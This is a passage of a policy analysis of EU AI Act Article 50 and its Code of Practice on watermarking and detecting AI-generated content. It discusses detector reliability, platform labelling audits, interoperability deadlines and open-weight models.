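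The Code lets a signatory restrict its detector for free-form text while weak results might mislead people, provided that verified experts with a legitimate need can still use it. This seems reasonable at current error rates. A university that ran 10,000 human-written essays through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 students. But those students could not run a restricted detector themselves, so they would depend on the company that produced the result. Delbianco and colleagues also point out an awkward incentive, because a less reliable detector gives a provider better grounds for keeping it private, and reliability depends partly on how much the provider invests.

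### Is the duty achievable for text?

The case that it is not has five premises:

1. Article 50(2) requires marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.
2. Free-form text can carry only a watermark.
3. Short or predictable text offers too few choices for reliable detection.
4. Ordinary editing weakens the signal, and no watermark can withstand every deliberate attempt at removal while the text keeps its quality.
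5. Each provider uses its own key, so no single detector can read every company's mark.

If all five hold, no provider of a chatbot can comply.

In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, Puccetti (2026) found that existing methods come close to meeting each requirement separately but that none meets all of them. This is partly because the requirements conflict. A mark that survives heavy editing also survives when someone rewrites a harmless answer into an offensive one, which then appears to come from the provider. Signed metadata resists that kind of forgery but is easy to remove. Companies' use of separate keys is a lesser obstacle, because they can let each other submit text to their detectors without sharing the keys.

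The argument fails because its first premise leaves out the words "as far as this is technically feasible". Puccetti reads them as an acknowledgement of the problem. Delbianco and colleagues write that "A duty to mark is not a warranty of detectability." A provider that applies the best available watermark can comply even if its detector misses a third of short texts. This seems legally correct, and it means that a negative result is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

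For now, it is mostly the provider who establishes what is feasible. The Code accepts internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist, so a company can choose the texts, their length, the amount of editing and the false-positive rate, all of which affect the result. Nemecek and colleagues found that the available benchmarks differ on these same points, so a watermark could pass one and fail another. They also found no body that could accredit an independent auditor, and no provider that had published how it calibrates its detector.

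A provider could also overstate how much editing its mark survives by honest mistake. Delbianco and colleagues show that, for a text of 4,000 tokens, a provider that assumes its detector can pick out the undamaged tokens would claim that the mark survives the replacement of 36% of tokens. The limit in their simulation was 20%. An authority reviewing the provider's report might not notice the error unless it reruns the test.

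Internal testing is defensible as a stopgap, since authorities could hardly have waited for agreed benchmarks. It will become harder to defend because much of the missing evidence is easy to produce. Nemecek and colleagues ask providers to release matched output with and without the mark, which takes little more than switching a setting, and to disclose how strong the watermark is and when it switches off. Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate that lists the languages, text lengths and amounts of editing for which a detector's error rates hold. If providers do not supply such evidence, the Commission can impose common rules under Article 50(7) where it finds the Code inadequate.

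## Whether marks survive online and who can read them

Suppose someone saves the news website's AI-generated flood video and posts it on social media. If the website put its label beside the video, the label isn't copied with it, and a private person has no duty to add a new one. That leaves the provider's signed metadata and watermark, which help a viewer only if at least one survives the upload, a detector can read it, and somebody shows the viewer the result.

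### How marks get lost

Metadata can be lost without anyone trying to hide anything, because it stays with a file only if every program that handles the file copies it. Platforms usually convert an upload into smaller versions for different screens, and the conversion software can leave the metadata out. A screenshot is a new file with none of the original's metadata.

The watermark can survive all this, although compression and cropping may weaken it. It may also help recover the lost metadata. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling* explains that a watermark can contain a unique identifier that leads back to the original record. But watermarks may also be removable. The EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, notes that internet users have built tools that they say remove Google's SynthID.

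The Code's rules on preserving marks (Bontcheva and colleagues) concern metadata. Signatories must keep existing metadata marks, as far as feasible, when a user feeds a marked file into their system. For example, an AI photo editor should not remove the mark from a picture made with a rival's generator. Signatories must also prohibit deliberate removal of metadata marks in their terms of use, and they may not sell or promote tools designed to get around marks. However, the terms of use do not bind people who receive the file without having agreed to them.

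Much of the metadata disappears on platforms, and neither the Act nor the Code requires platforms to keep it. The Code encourages signatories that run a platform to preserve metadata marks, and the European Commission "strongly" encourages all platforms to preserve marks and labels.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to imposing a duty. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections. The DSA lists prominent marking of deepfakes as a possible measure but does not make it compulsory. In *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the law firm Slaughter and May asks whether the platform should be liable for carrying an unlabelled deepfake, or the provider for a mark that failed. The firm leaves the question open, and a court may have to settle it.

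### What four platforms label

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube automatically label AI-generated images and videos. Three of its five authors also ran the earlier audit of image generators. On 21 September, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down the street. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark. The researchers posted the files from an empty account and checked for AI labels after 24 hours.

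They had also collected 10,722 public posts at the end of August. Fifteen of their search terms concerned risky subjects, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five concerned AI.

| Platform | Test uploads that the platform labelled | Posts on risky subjects with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% |

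The right-hand column is not a success rate, because nobody knows how many of those posts were AI-generated. In the upload test, which is more informative, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Some of the unlabelled files did carry a mark from the provider. OpenAI's image and video both had C2PA credentials, and Instagram and X labelled both. TikTok labelled neither and YouTube did not label the video, although both platforms name C2PA metadata among the signals they look for.

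The researchers downloaded their own posts, where the platforms allowed it, and ran the detectors again. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's detectors could read, which were probably the watermarks. This supports the Code's two-layer approach for images and video. But the researchers found SynthID in the output of only three of the ten tools (Gemini, OpenAI and Runway), so most of the others seem to have relied on the layer that the platforms strip.

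Three of the researchers checked 500 of the collected posts by eye for deepfakes, using the Commission's July reading of the definition. They identified 43 among the 400 posts on risky subjects, and only 14 of these (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

With 43 cases, sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The figure also does not describe the platforms as a whole, because the posts were found through keyword searches. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts that they had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label, so marks can evidently reveal AI content that trained people miss.

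These results don't measure the effect of Article 50, because some of the posts dated back to 2023 and older AI systems still had until December to comply. Platform labelling does seem to have improved. In an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. Indicator used fewer AI tools, so the comparison is only a rough one.

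A platform can also detect a mark but put the label where viewers don't immediately see it. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels were only in the post's description, one or two clicks away, and on YouTube 18% were. Labelling only some AI content may also do some harm. Some user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

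### A free detector from every company

If the platform doesn't show that content is marked, viewers have to check for themselves. Bontcheva and colleagues require every signatory to offer a detector that covers each kind of mark it uses. The detector can be a published specification, a downloadable program or an online service. It must be open to the general public if they may see the content, except for the weaker detectors for free-form text.

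The detector must be free, except that a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files if the service is expensive to run. Regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups never pay and can submit any number of files. Where feasible, the result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, and users can request a signed copy. The provider must delete the submitted file immediately. If the provider replaces its detector, the new one must still read the old marks. If the provider shuts down, the authorities receive the detector.

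These terms suit anyone who already suspects a particular company's system, but most people who come across a doubtful picture don't know which system made it. For signed metadata this hardly matters, because C2PA is an open standard and one tool can read the metadata from every company that follows it. IPTC (2026), which develops technical standards for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata. But each watermark generally needs its own detector, and IPTC describes fact-checkers uploading images by hand to one company's system after another.

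A thorough check could involve dozens of detectors, even though some of the 103 providers that have signed the Code share a watermark and not all of them generate images. Running so many detectors takes time and makes false alarms more likely. If someone runs a genuine photograph through 100 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reports a mark is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a rate of one in a million, the chance is about one in 10,000. A rate that looks tolerable in one company's test report could therefore be too high for a combined search, and the Code sets no maximum.

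A check that finds no marks is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that the company's tool gives no definite answer in that case, since someone may have stripped the marks. According to Faegre Drinker, the first draft of the Code suggested that detectors from developers of general-purpose models should also recognise AI content that carries no mark. The final Code makes this optional because the drafters did not consider the technique mature enough.

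### Connecting the detectors by February

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Bontcheva and colleagues let them choose among several methods:

- **Routed queries.** Detectors accept requests in a common format. A person submits a picture once, and software forwards the query to the relevant companies and interprets their answers.
- **A signpost.** The content carries an extra mark that anyone can read and that identifies the right detector. Nobody has to try them all.
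- **A shared detector.** A group of signatories runs one tool that recognises all of their marks. Any other signatory must be able to join, including small companies.

A signatory may also use another method that achieves comparable results.

The signpost looks like the most efficient option, and it keeps a private picture from going to companies that had nothing to do with it. But a mark that anyone can read is also easier to find and erase. If someone erased it, the hidden watermark would still be there, but the checker would have to try every detector. Someone could also forge a signpost to send people to the wrong company, although that company's detector should then find nothing. The Code requires safeguards against misuse and does not allow the signpost to weaken the other watermarks.

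Each company can choose its own method, so if one group adopts signposts and another builds a shared detector, a fact-checker needs both. The Code reduces this risk by requiring shared detectors to work with other solutions, but it does not name one system that everybody must support. The European Commission regards separate detectors as temporary. It wants a standard, privacy-preserving tool that works for every provider and that people can run on their own devices.

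Progress so far has come mainly from companies adopting the same watermark. OpenAI now uses SynthID for images, and heise online reports that the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs have announced that they will join. ElevenLabs has not signed the Code, so commercial interest seems to be part of the reason. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google opened the detector to the public in October. The detector recognises content from four companies but does not allow bulk queries, so Google would need to provide separate access for fact-checkers and the other groups to whom the Code promises unlimited use.

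One detector shared by four companies is better than four separate detectors, but the service and the watermark are still Google's, whereas the Code describes a consortium open to every signatory. No company appears to have announced a system for routing queries or a public signpost by early December, two months before the deadline, though companies may be preparing one privately.

### Models that anyone can download

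An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. The Act's general exemption for open-source AI does not cover Article 50, so an open-source image app must mark its pictures. But Article 50 applies to AI systems, and the European Commission does not treat a model published on its own as a system, so the duty falls on whoever builds an app around the model and puts it on the market. The Code only encourages the model's developer to build in a watermark and supply a detector before release.

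The mark then depends on the person running the model. If separate code adds the watermark, that person can delete the code. Signing metadata requires a private key, and if the key comes with a download, anyone could extract it and sign other files. The Code therefore relaxes its key-protection rules for software that runs locally.

A watermark trained into the weights is harder to remove, because there is no separate watermarking step to switch off. The first draft of the Code would have required signatories to include one in open-weight models. The second draft dropped the requirement, and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, asked the drafters to restore it.

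According to WITNESS, open-source developers objected that marking through the weights is technically difficult and has limits, and there was also a dispute over whether the Act allowed such a requirement. This is WITNESS's summary of its opponents' case, which they might put more strongly themselves. WITNESS accepts that heavy retraining, or merging a model with another, can defeat current techniques. It proposes that the original developer mark the model, that people who adapt it preserve the mark where they can, and that hosting sites check that the models they distribute have one. It argues that "imperfect friction is still friction" and that, without this measure, people who spread disinformation with downloaded models face no obstacle.

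The developers have the better legal argument, because the Code exists to help companies show compliance with Article 50(2), which does not cover bare models. But WITNESS is right about the gap. In the earlier audit of image generators, the systems hosted on Hugging Face were the least likely to mark their images. A rule for new models would narrow the gap slowly, since nobody can recall the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

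### What the drafters accepted

WITNESS asked for stronger rules for providers on four subjects, including open-weight models and privacy. The final Code partly met the request on privacy but adopted very little of what WITNESS wanted on the other three.

| Subject | What WITNESS wanted | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | No personal information in metadata by default, and a right to remove it later | Discourages sensitive information in metadata; no specific right to remove it |
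| Provenance chain | A compulsory record of the AI tools and operations used, with personal details protected | Signatories keep existing metadata marks; the fuller record is optional |
| Open-weight models | A watermark in the weights | Encouragement only |
| Public reporting | Published summaries of compliance and test results, or access on request | Documentation for the authorities when they ask for it |

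WITNESS argued that the draft's treatment of the provenance chain confused information about how a picture was made with information about who made it. A record of the tools used to generate and alter a picture need not identify the person who used them. The distinction is fair, and such a record would help a journalist trace a picture's origins. But Article 50(2) requires only that people can detect AI involvement, and the European Commission confirms that providers need not keep a full history.

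The case for public reporting is stronger. WITNESS reasoned that companies that gain a regulatory advantage from signing should give the public some evidence in return. Under the final Code, signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, which weakens the argument a little. Even so, published error rates would let outsiders compare providers without waiting for an authority to act.

Several other changes made the Code cheaper or easier for providers to follow. Faegre Drinker reported that the first draft called for logging or fingerprinting, and both are now optional. In March, HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) described a requirement for independently verified benchmarks from companies that wanted to use other techniques. The final Code relaxed this for the time being. The second draft, in the copy that WITNESS annotated, also placed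 directions to the provider's detector in the metadata, which would have shown people where to check any file whose metadata survived. The final text does not require these directions.

OpenAI had asked for a practical Code, and Meta signed the final one with reservations about the number of labels. It is hard to tell which objection led to which change, and some of the dropped measures had real technical problems. News organisations got some of what they needed. IPTC expects the new detectors to let outside developers automate checks that journalists now do by hand. It also thinks detectors may have to show users the information publishers add to their metadata.

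### Are the gaps structural?

In March 2026, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues argued in *Transparency as Architecture* that adding marks to finished AI systems could not satisfy Article 50(2). They examined automated fact-checking and the generation of synthetic data for training other models. Their paper predates the final Code and the Guidelines, which answer several of its objections.

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, Article 50(2) does not require a provider to add a visible mark, but the provider does need a detector with understandable results. Schmitt and colleagues had taken the article to require a label that people can understand as well as a machine-readable mark. On that basis, they warned that a model might learn the visible watermark in its training data instead of the subject of the picture. An invisible watermark could still distort training, but the Guidelines exclude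 output that passes only between machines. That exclusion would seem to cover data that goes straight into training without anyone looking at it. The Guidelines do not mention training data by name, so a dataset that people also browse is a harder case.

Schmitt and colleagues also see a conflict between the legal requirement of reliability and language models that give different answers to the same question. Bontcheva and colleagues apply "reliability" to the detector, so a chatbot can phrase its answer differently every time and still comply, provided the detector recognises each version. Schmitt and colleagues' related objection that nobody has defined how much reliability is enough still holds.

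The fact-checking example is more convincing. An AI system drafts a verdict, a journalist rewrites it, and no existing format records which parts each of them wrote. The law does not require such a record, since mixed content counts as AI-generated or manipulated. But the journalist's editing may also destroy the text watermark, and neither the Code nor the Guidelines can prevent that. After the journalist's review, the article would usually not need a label either.

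Schmitt and colleagues were also right that one provider's tool may be unable to read another's watermark, which they considered a breach of the interoperability requirement. The Code treats this incompatibility as a problem that companies can solve by February, and the spread of SynthID suggests they can solve at least part of it.
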